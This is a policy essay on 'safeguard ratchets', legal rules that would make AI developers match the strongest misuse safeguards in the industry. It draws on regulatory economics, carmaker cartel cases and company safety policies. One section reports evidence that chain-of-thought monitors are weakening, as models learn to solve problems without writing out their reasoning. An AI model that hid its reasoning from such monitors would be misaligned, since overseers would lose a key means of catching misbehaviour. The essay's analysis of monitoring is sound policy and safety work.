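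In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) model a planner who cannot make a binding promise, an assumption they considered more realistic than that of earlier work. The planner doesn't know whether a firm is productive. A productive firm makes more profit when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to imitate an unproductive one. The model shows that the planner may have to pay more at first than would otherwise be sensible, in order to learn which kind of firm it is. In the tractor example, the first-year bonus would have to rise above $1,400 per tractor before the manager would reveal what the factory can do.

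An AI law would create the same problem if it required each developer to match its own best past result. A company whose classifier once resisted attack for 40 hours would have to maintain that level, while a careless competitor whose text filter lasted one hour would only have to maintain one hour. Developers would soon learn to hold back in tests, since a strong result would raise the standard they had to meet later.

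### Using other companies' results

One way to avoid the problem is to leave a company's own performance out of its target. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes this for regulated monopolies, which have little reason to cut costs if the regulator then cuts their prices. The price a company receives would depend on the costs of identical companies, so it would keep the savings if it became more efficient and lose money if it didn't. Shleifer compares this to Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, which pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

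Whether a safeguard ratchet has this property depends on the statistic it uses. In the earlier example, five developers have safeguards that resist attack for 1, 2, 6, 10 and 40 hours. Suppose the leader improves from 40 hours to 80.

| Each developer must match | Leader's duty | Other developers' duty |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best past result | Rises from 40 to 80 | Stays at 1, 2, 6 and 10 |
| The highest score in the industry | Rises from 40 to 80 | Rises from 40 to 80 |
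| The second-highest score | Stays at 10 | Stays at 10 |
| The best score among the *other* developers | Stays at 10 | Rises from 40 to 80 |

If everyone has to match the highest score, the leader's improvement raises its own duty, just as the factory's did. But here four competitors also have to reach 80 hours, and the leader is already there. If everyone has to match the second-highest score, the improvement doesn't change anyone's duty. The leader has no reason to hide the improvement, but the public gains nothing from the other four until one of them catches up.

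The rule in the last row is closest to Shleifer's proposal. The leader can improve without raising its own duty, and everyone else has to follow. But the leader could legally fall back to 10 hours, and attackers would move to its model. Competitors would also complain, with some justification, that the company most able to protect the public had the lightest duty.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition weakens the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed large ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it. But their experiment was about a labour market, and AI developers cannot change regulators as easily as workers can change employers, so the result supports a ratchet only indirectly.

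### How the leader can gain

A strict rule costs every company something, but it can still benefit a company that complies more cheaply than its competitors. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called the strategy of seeking this advantage "raising rivals' costs."

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) compares this benefit with the ratchet effect in a model of pollution rules. The regulator announces a standard, and the companies decide how much to invest in making compliance cheaper. The regulator then sees what they achieved and can change the standard, and the companies compete for customers. Puller calculated the results for one company and for two, with a regulator that could commit to its first standard and with one that could not.

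| Companies in the market | Regulator | Innovation by each company | Share of the possible benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Keeps its first standard | 0.12 | 98 percent |
| One | Adjusts the standard to innovation | 0 | 83 percent |
| Two | Keeps its first standard | 0.10 | 100 percent |
| Two | Adjusts the standard to innovation | 0.08 | 99 percent |

A monopolist that faces an adjustable standard doesn't innovate, because any progress would bring a stricter rule. With two companies, holding back is risky because the other company can innovate, bring about a stricter standard and leave the company that held back with the higher costs. Competition therefore removes most of the damage from the ratchet effect in this example.

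The result depends on innovations being hard to copy. When Puller let 40 percent of each company's innovation pass to its competitor, each company innovated half as much, and at 80 percent innovation stopped. AI safeguards can probably be copied in part. Anthropic has published a lot about its classifiers, and engineers change jobs, but each developer still has to train detectors for its own model.

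The answer also depends on how far behind the competitor is. If complying costs the competitor slightly more than it costs the leader, the regulator in the model eases the standard to keep the market competitive, and the leader has almost no reason to innovate further. If it costs the competitor a lot more, the leader may innovate heavily and drive the competitor out of business. An AI regulator would face the same choice, since a requirement that only Anthropic and OpenAI could meet would leave customers with two suppliers.

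Puller doesn't claim that the figures apply to all industries, because they come from simple assumptions about costs and demand. The regulator in the model also knows exactly what each company can do, so the model doesn't cover companies that hide their capabilities. But some real companies have wanted stricter rules. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger energy standards. The chemical company DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and supported international limits on them. DuPont made CFCs itself, but smaller producers were taking part of that market and were far behind on substitutes.

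For an AI developer, the gain would depend on timing. Suppose a new safeguard costs the leader $10 million a year to run. While no competitor has it, the leader also loses $15 million a year from customers who dislike the extra refusals. Once the law requires everyone to match it, those customers have no reason to leave, and competitors' higher prices bring the leader another $20 million a year. The leader is then $10 million a year better off than if it had never introduced the safeguard. But if competitors have a year to comply, the leader first loses $25 million, which takes two and a half years to earn back once the duty applies. Anthropic replaced its 2025 classifier design within a year, so the advantage from one safeguard may not last that long.

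A leading developer that expects to gain from a ratchet will probably offer the regulator evidence that its own safeguard should be the standard. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, examines how companies use scientific information to get rules that favour them, including stricter standards on their own products. Such evidence may be accurate, but a regulator should have someone else repeat the tests. AI companies have shown little sign so far of lobbying for a ratchet. Amodei's five principles for legislation don't include one, although Anthropic would be among the companies most likely to benefit.

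### What the leader can still lose

Today, a developer can loosen a strict safeguard if it blocks too many honest users. One Anthropic model, for example, began answering many more harmless biology questions during SecureBio's month of tests. Under a ratchet based on the highest score, the earlier, stricter setting might already have become the legal minimum. That risk would give a cautious developer, which prefers to start strict and relax as it learns, a reason to start with a weaker setting, probably when its model was newest and least understood.

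The same problem applies to trials. A developer may want to try an expensive detector on one product before deciding whether to use it more widely. If the regulator treats a successful trial as proof of what the whole industry can do, the developer may have to add the detector to everything it sells, including cheap models for which the extra computing is a much larger share of the cost. The developer can avoid this risk by not running the trial.

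To prove that a safeguard works, a developer also has to show it to someone. The details could leak to attackers, and competitors learn what is possible and may learn how to do it, which reduces the leader's advantage. Even if the developer publishes only a score, competitors can use it to decide whose engineers to hire.

If the rule has a cost test, a developer can keep the requirement low by exaggerating a safeguard's cost, without hiding its strength. In the earlier example with dollar figures, the requirement rose fivefold once developer E's safeguard passed the cost test. To avoid the increase, E could have kept submitting its most expensive setting for testing and said that nothing cheaper worked.

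### Carmakers that agreed not to compete

Two antitrust cases show how companies can hold back an industry's standard by acting together. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. TIME reported then that the case centred on a part that feeds unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. The part cost the customer $5 to $10. The department said the companies could have installed it a year earlier but agreed to wait.

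The department also accused executives of lying when they said it would be "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. It said the carmakers installed them only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

The carmakers denied all of this, and no court ruled on whether it was true. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without bringing charges, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The companies then settled without admitting liability. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

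The European case is stronger evidence because the companies acknowledged taking part. Modern diesel cars can clean their exhaust with AdBlue, a fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides, and a larger tank lets a car use more of it between refills. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) explains that from 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. This limited competition to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

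The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million but spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, as saying the companies "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required".

Neither case proves that the carmakers feared stricter rules. Bigger tanks cost money and take up space, which might have been reason enough to agree. But the companies would not have needed an agreement if each had been better off holding back on its own. The cases therefore fit Puller's model fairly well, since competition gives each company a reason to improve unless its competitors promise not to.

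That is a concern for AI because the industry is small and its leading companies already meet to discuss safety. If the three strongest developers agreed to stop at 10 hours of resistance, a ratchet would stop there too. They might find it easiest to agree informally, for example not to market products on the strength of their safeguards. Leniency for the first company to confess, as Daimler received, would help expose explicit agreements but not tacit ones.

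Developers also have good reasons to cooperate, for instance to warn each other about a new jailbreak. In the car case, the Commission's competition department saw no reason to investigate the companies for jointly developing AdBlue dosing software, standardising the filler neck, or setting minimum quality requirements that each company could exceed. By the same logic, AI developers could share attacks, test methods and minimum standards, but could not agree on a maximum strength for safeguards or on how long to delay a new classifier.

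The American courts eventually drew a similar distinction. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) still forbade agreements to delay pollution controls but expressly allowed joint research. It also let the carmakers file joint statements with regulators, provided they did not agree to withhold their individual views. That condition would be valuable for AI, because a regulator needs to hear from the one company that thinks a higher standard is possible.

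### Do such rules freeze technology?

A broader objection is that rules based on the best available technology discourage companies from inventing anything better. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart were among the leading critics of these rules in the 1980s. Their article *Reforming Environmental Law* describes the American system as requiring a plant to install whatever technology is available, unless the cost would shut down the plant or industry. A company gains nothing by doing better, because it may have to install any better method it invents. Critics have therefore often preferred market incentives, such as permits that a company with a clean plant can sell to one with a dirty plant.

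The United States tried both approaches on sulphur dioxide from coal power plants. From the late 1970s, most new plants had to install scrubbers, which clean the smoke, and generally had to remove 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide. The Clean Air Act of 1990 replaced that requirement with tradable permits.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, matched patents with data from individual plants and found that inventions from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing pollution. Inventions from the 1990s did both. This supports the critics, but Popp also found that companies patented more inventions before 1990 than after, so the older rules directed innovation towards lower costs rather than stopping it.

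The result is weaker evidence about ratchets than it seems. Popp mentions that companies may hold back if regulators respond to new technology with stricter standards, but did not test this. A fixed 90 percent target is enough to explain the findings, since a company gains nothing by removing 95 percent when the law requires 90. A working ratchet would at least create a market for the better equipment, because other plants would soon need it.

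Other research is more favorable to regulation. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation did more than public research spending to stimulate inventions for controlling sulphur dioxide, and that even the expectation of regulation helped. Hounshell also co-wrote a study of nitrogen oxide patents in Japan, Germany and the United States, which similarly found that innovations in control technology appeared only after strict rules were in place.

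Permits also may not encourage innovation as much as their supporters say. *Does Emissions Trading Encourage Innovation?* (Driesen, 2003) examines this question. Under a trading scheme, a polluter can buy extra reductions from someone else, which rewards the seller for improving but lets the buyer avoid developing anything new. The second effect would be especially harmful for AI, because attackers would look for the developer that had bought permits instead of improving its safeguards.

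*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a literature review, reports some evidence that strict and disruptive rules promote radical innovation, while a "moving target" that gradually becomes stricter leads to small improvements. A ratchet is a moving target, so it would probably produce cheaper classifiers and slightly better detectors rather than a completely new way of preventing misuse.

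A ratchet may do much of its job with only small improvements. *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) distinguishes innovation from diffusion, the wide adoption of existing technology. Diffusion is the main purpose of a ratchet. Suppose the rule makes the leader so cautious that its safeguards improve to only 30 hours of resistance instead of 40, but raises the weakest developer's from 1 hour to 10. An attacker who can choose between equally useful models now needs 10 hours instead of 1, so the public is better off despite slower progress at the top.

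Losing 10 hours from the leader's safeguards matters when only the leader's model is capable enough to help with a serious attack. A required safety case would then give the leader a separate reason to keep improving them.

### The Race to the Top

If market pressure already spreads good safeguards, it is harder to justify a legal duty that might discourage the leader. Amodei says the pressure behind his "Race to the Top" is very strong, and that people underestimate it because it usually works without anyone coordinating it. He says that when other companies hear from recruits they lost, they change their priorities "almost without fail". He accepts that commercial competition also lowers safety standards, and says the pressure to raise them is strongest when it comes from the leading company.

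Some of the evidence on safeguards fits his account. Google's researchers cited Anthropic's work on activation detectors and put similar ones into Gemini, and OpenAI's safeguards did as well as Anthropic's in FAR.AI's tests. But FAR.AI found those large gaps in July 2026, about 18 months after Anthropic published its first paper on Constitutional Classifiers.

FAR.AI's results cannot show how large the gaps would have been without voluntary pressure, and OpenAI may have built strong safeguards for its own reasons. But if imitation were as reliable as Amodei suggests, a year and a half should have been enough for other well-funded companies to adopt at least the basic techniques. The Race to the Top seems to influence only some companies, and the amount of misuse depends heavily on the companies it doesn't influence.

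A ratchet would partly undermine the race. If the law makes everyone adopt a practice, Anthropic can no longer attract recruits by being the only company that has it. It would have to find a new one, which might be good for the public, but each improvement would help it recruit for less time. However, a ratchet can work even if the company with the best safeguards isn't the commercial leader. A small company that built the best classifier could raise the standard for the whole industry, even if hardly any of its competitors' recruits had heard of the company.

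Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. A company like that might keep improving its safeguards even if the law gave it no advantage. Lawmakers should not rely on this, because the next safeguard leader may have different priorities.

### Protecting the leader's incentives

Whether the leader prefers a short or long lead time depends on how customers respond to its safeguards. If strong safeguards drive customers away, the leader wants its competitors to face the same duty as soon as possible. In the earlier example, cutting the lead time from a year to six months would halve its initial loss to $12.5 million. But if banks and hospitals pay extra for the safest model, the leader would rather keep that advantage for longer. A regulator has little reason to lengthen the lead time for the leader's sake, since weakly defended models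 stay on sale until it ends.

Temporary relief for the leader is more promising. American environmental law has used innovation waivers, which give a company extra time to comply while it tries a new technology. An AI regulator could give similar relief to the developer whose safeguard set the current requirement. Suppose the leader's model resisted attack for 40 hours, this became the standard, and a competitor's model then reached 60. The former leader could have 18 months to match the new standard, while everyone else had six. Its model would still meet the 40-hour standard in the meantime, so this exemption would be much less dangerous than one for a weak developer.

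The regulator could also ignore the results of small trials for a fixed period, perhaps six months, much as the Clean Air Act leaves out some recent improvements. The period should end early if the developer puts the safeguard into its main products. Otherwise, companies would keep describing finished safeguards as trials.

Paid licensing would reward the leader more directly. Suppose a competitor would have to spend $50 million to build an equally good classifier on its own, but only $10 million with the leader's rules, training data and test attacks. If the leader charges a $20 million fee for them, the competitor still saves $20 million. The leader then has a reason to help others comply, instead of hoping that they will find compliance expensive. But each additional company with access to the training data increases the risk of a leak.

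The regulator would need to know about any patents before it sets the requirement. Puller describes how the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator in 1991 that refiners could make cleaner gasoline fairly cheaply. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with Unocal's pending patent, which the company had not mentioned. In 1995 Unocal announced that it would collect royalties, and courts awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. By contrast, a 1982 judgment required American carmakers to license many older pollution-control patents without charge. Requiring free licences may suit companies accused of colluding, but it would give an honest leading AI developer less reason to invest.

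Outside testing makes it harder to hide a safeguard that already exists. The government examiners that ARI proposes placing inside every developer could find an unpublished detector or notice that a company had submitted its most expensive setting. But they could not find a safeguard that the company had decided not to build, and their presence would not give it a reason to build one. Similarly, an inspector who discovered that the tractor factory could make 140 tractors would not give the manager a reason to expand its capacity to 160.

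Companies that sell safeguards rather than models could supply some of the missing effort. They want the requirement to rise because a stricter one brings them customers. If the Justice Department's account was right, outside suppliers forced the American carmakers to act in the 1960s. A regulator could count a safeguard company's result on a downloadable model once someone had reproduced it on a commercial one.

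The European Code already offers the leader a small benefit. In recital (f) of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that the chapter should encourage developers to advance the state of the art. Under the recital, showing equal or better safety by more efficient means should count as such an advance and merit "consideration for wider adoption". A developer could therefore argue for replacing an expensive classifier with a cheaper one that protects equally well, as Anthropic did in 2026. The recital also counts it as progress when a method blocks misuse without blocking useful biomedical work, so a leader could get credit for reducing wrongful refusals.

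Recital (f) provides no money, extra time or exemption, and "wider adoption" could mean that competitors benefit from the leader's research. The developer also has to demonstrate that the cheaper method is at least as safe. The Code has no common test of safeguards, so the developer and the AI Office could easily disagree about whether the method meets that standard.

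## Can the requirement ever go down?

The requirement sometimes has to be loosened. A safeguard may stop working, a cheaper one may do the same job, or competitors may do less. A broken or outdated safeguard is a good reason to change which safeguards developers must run, but not to accept weaker protection permanently. Competitors' carelessness is usually a poor reason to lower the requirement, but the European Code and the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic already include clauses that allow developers to do less when competitors do.

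### When a safeguard stops working

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user cannot see it. A reasoning monitor is a separate system that checks this text for problems. Timm and colleagues recommend such monitors because they may catch a model that is about to help with a harmful request, even if the answer is encoded.

The monitor is useful only if the model writes down the steps that matter. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), added that some were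 weakening faster than the institute had expected.

In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The Chinese news site iFeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before could solve only problems that take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls its two measures imperfect.

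These results do not show that reasoning monitors have failed against misuse. The institute's main concern is catching AI agents that misbehave on their own, and solving a mathematics problem without writing out the reasoning is different from helping with a weapon. But if the monitors catch less each year and a 2026 law required every developer to run one, developers might still be paying in 2028 for a monitor that stopped few attackers and blocked some honest users. They would also have less money and staff for a defence that worked.

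A law that requires a level of performance avoids this problem, but a new attack can put developers in breach of it even if they have changed nothing. Suppose the law requires safeguards to resist expert attack for 10 hours, and five developers' safeguards last 10, 11, 12, 15 and 40 hours. If someone then finds an attack that halves all of these times, four of the five developers will be breaking the law.

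The regulator could order four products off the market, but that would hurt many honest users. It could ignore the breach, but developers would learn that the requirement is optional. It could cut the requirement to 5 hours, but then no developer would have to restore the lost protection. It would do better to keep the 10-hour requirement and give developers a short, fixed period to meet it again.

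That extra time should depend on why the safeguard failed. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider how their own decisions affect monitoring. OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture make it better at reasoning without writing. A developer could therefore adopt a new design and tell the regulator that the required monitor no longer works. Because that developer knew about the change in advance, it should have to replace the lost protection before release. A developer surprised by an outside attack has a better claim to extra time.

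### When a cheaper safeguard does the same job

If a law had specifically required Anthropic's 2025 classifiers and could never be relaxed, the company would have had to keep paying for them after it built a cheaper design.

Under the sensible rule in ARI's blueprint, advances in safety research may justify relaxing technical standards, but the public must never have a lower "safety margin" than in the previous review cycle. Developers could drop a classifier if something else protected people equally well, but not just because it was expensive. Nor could a regulator lower protection because of new cost estimates alone, as EPA has proposed to do for some leachate.

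ARI's phrase could mean two things, however. If "safety margin" means how well a safeguard resists attack, a developer has to keep the safeguard's score from falling. If it means the public's level of risk, the rule is far more demanding, because a more capable model needs stronger safeguards to keep the risk the same.

In the earlier invented example, a more capable model raised the expected number of attacks from 0.002 to 0.1 a year. If "safety margin" means risk, safeguards would have to become 50 times as effective to return it to 0.002, even if no competitor had improved. The requirement would then be a cap on harm as well as a ratchet. Congress would have to choose between the two meanings, because developers would argue for the one that is easier to meet.

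A regulator also needs a way to decide whether a replacement is as good as the current safeguard. Because no test is perfectly precise, the regulator might accept any replacement that scores within 10 percent of the current safeguard. After five replacements, each 10 percent weaker than the last, protection would fall to $0.9^5$, or 59 percent, of its original level, even though each replacement would have passed the test. The regulator can prevent this by comparing every replacement with the original requirement instead of the most recent safeguard.

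Anthropic has made itself a similar promise about chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the details of its protections may change but the company will keep them equally or more robust over time. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The company adds that it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting, a difficulty any performance rule has to deal with.

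### When competitors do less

The European Code's commitment to protect models from theft can stop applying to a model as other models improve. Under the European Commission's text, it does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

This exemption covers theft, not misuse safeguards, and the argument for it is weaker if extended to misuse. A model can be less capable overall but better at virology. A free chatbot is also much easier to use than a downloadable model with trillions of parameters, which needs expensive hardware. And a single company, even one that never signed the Code, could remove the duty for many others by publishing its weights.

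OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has a clause that does apply to safeguards. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI says it would first do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
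- keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably meaning more protective than the competitor's.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remains the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

The clause has some logic, because safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, and FAR.AI's figures illustrate how it could do damage. If the two companies' models were equally capable, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until a universal jailbreak cost $60 instead of over $14,000 and still be more protective than SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 cost $58 to jailbreak. OpenAI could then argue that it had added no extra risk.

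If SpaceXAI and Google then improved their safeguards to the $14,000 level, the cheapest jailbreak would cost $60, only $2 more than before. None of the four conditions would make OpenAI restore its old safeguards once its competitors had improved. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest it has not.

Outsiders might also struggle to tell whether OpenAI had lowered its requirements, because the framework leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concludes that the policy's treatment of the level of assurance "isn't much of a commitment".

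### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company, whatever others did, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

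Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, includes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
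| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The promise in the last row is a voluntary safeguard ratchet with a cost test. It avoids the incentive problem described earlier because Anthropic's own improvements do not raise its target. But it has no deadline, and Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence about a competitor is strong enough.

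The promises to delay leave a large gap. Suppose three companies have highly capable models, and two of them, including Anthropic, can show that the risk is contained while the third cannot. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not every competitor has strong protections. A close race with at least one careless company is probably the most likely situation, and one such company is enough to release Anthropic from both promises.

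Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. The policy also says that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers.

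Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a second article on the policy, he objects that people had made important decisions based on promises that Anthropic then broke. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake from the start.

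Anthropic's argument is much stronger as a reason not to pause development than as a reason to weaken misuse safeguards. A company may well fall behind if it stops training models for a year, but it will not fall behind because it keeps running a classifier that adds 1 percent to its computing costs. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, because its promise to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons does not depend on what competitors do.

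The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors' risks to justify its own. If Anthropic believes that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, it has to publish a comparison with those competitors and explain how this affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, have to approve the risk report. Anthropic can also be stricter than its commitments require, as it was with the release pause of November 2026. The policy says it would strongly consider a pause in circumstances beyond those its commitments cover.

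All of these promises are weakened by the company's ability to rewrite them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found provisions for updates in all twelve published company policies it examined. Companies need to be able to correct a bad policy, but a commitment they can edit cannot work as a ratchet. A law could keep the clause in Anthropic's policy that can raise the requirement and leave out the ones that can lower it. If every developer had to meet the same minimum, careful companies would also have less reason to fear being undercut, although foreign and downloadable models could still escape the rule.

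### How to loosen a rule safely

A duty to run a particular safeguard should lapse after a set period, such as 18 months, unless new tests show that the safeguard still stops attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so lawmakers should not assume that today's methods will keep working.

The required level of protection should not expire in the same way. EPA has left many water limits unrevised for decades, and if those limits had lapsed automatically, factories would have had no national limit. ARI's whole plan carries this risk because it would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Reviews in the later years and an audit by the Government Accountability Office would give Congress good evidence, but a deadlocked Congress could still let every minimum lapse on the same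 day.

Standards also need version numbers, as FAR.AI's already has. Each version should fix the attacks, the testers' budget and the tools they may use, so that developers know which test they have to pass. When a new version replaces an old one, the regulator should run both tests on the same safeguards. Suppose a safeguard that lasted 10 hours under the old test lasts only 4 under the new one. If the regulator has only hired better testers, 4 hours on the new test may represent the same protection as 10 on the old one, and the regulator can lower the number without weakening the standard. But if real attackers have also acquired the tools used in the new test, the public has lost protection and the 10-hour requirement should stand.

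Versions would also let a regulator correct its own errors. Suppose a safeguard never changes and its true resistance is 10 hours, but five yearly tests give 9, 12, 8, 14 and 10 hours. A ratchet that keeps the highest result would end at 14 hours, although the safeguard had not improved. The regulator should repeat a test before raising the requirement, and be able to withdraw an increase if later tests show the original result was wrong.

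New attacks call for faster action than a normal review. Besides the emergency orders described earlier, ARI wants developers to halt further development or deployment during a dispute over whether a protection is adequate. That is a cautious default, but specialists could dispute almost any safeguard, so the law would have to specify whose objections trigger a halt.

A repair period would cover the more common case, in which a new attack weakens several products but does not create an emergency. Developers that reported the attack promptly might get 30 days to restore their safeguards. In the meantime, they could limit the riskiest functions, such as detailed help with virology, to vetted users. A developer that hid the attack would get no extra time.

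A fixed minimum below the relative requirement would determine which products could stay fully available during the repair period. Suppose the relative requirement is 10 hours and the fixed minimum is 4, and a severe attack reduces the five developers' scores to 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hours. The developer at 8 hours can keep its model fully available while it makes repairs, but the other four, which are below the minimum, have to restrict the dangerous functions immediately.

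Sometimes the repairs will not fully succeed. If the five developers' best efforts reach only 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9 hours, a rule based on the second-highest score could reset the requirement from 10 hours to 7. The regulator should allow this only after independent testers confirm that the old level is no longer achievable at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, developers could lower the requirement by making weak repairs.

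ARI's rule, read literally, would forbid even this reset, so developers would have to keep the affected functions restricted until they got back to 10 hours. That may be right for biological weapons, but it would be harder to justify for hacking, because the restrictions would also hinder many defenders.

The fixed minimum should be based on the model's safety case, not on what competitors do. A regulator could then reset the relative requirement after a new attack without letting the most careless company determine how far the requirement falls.
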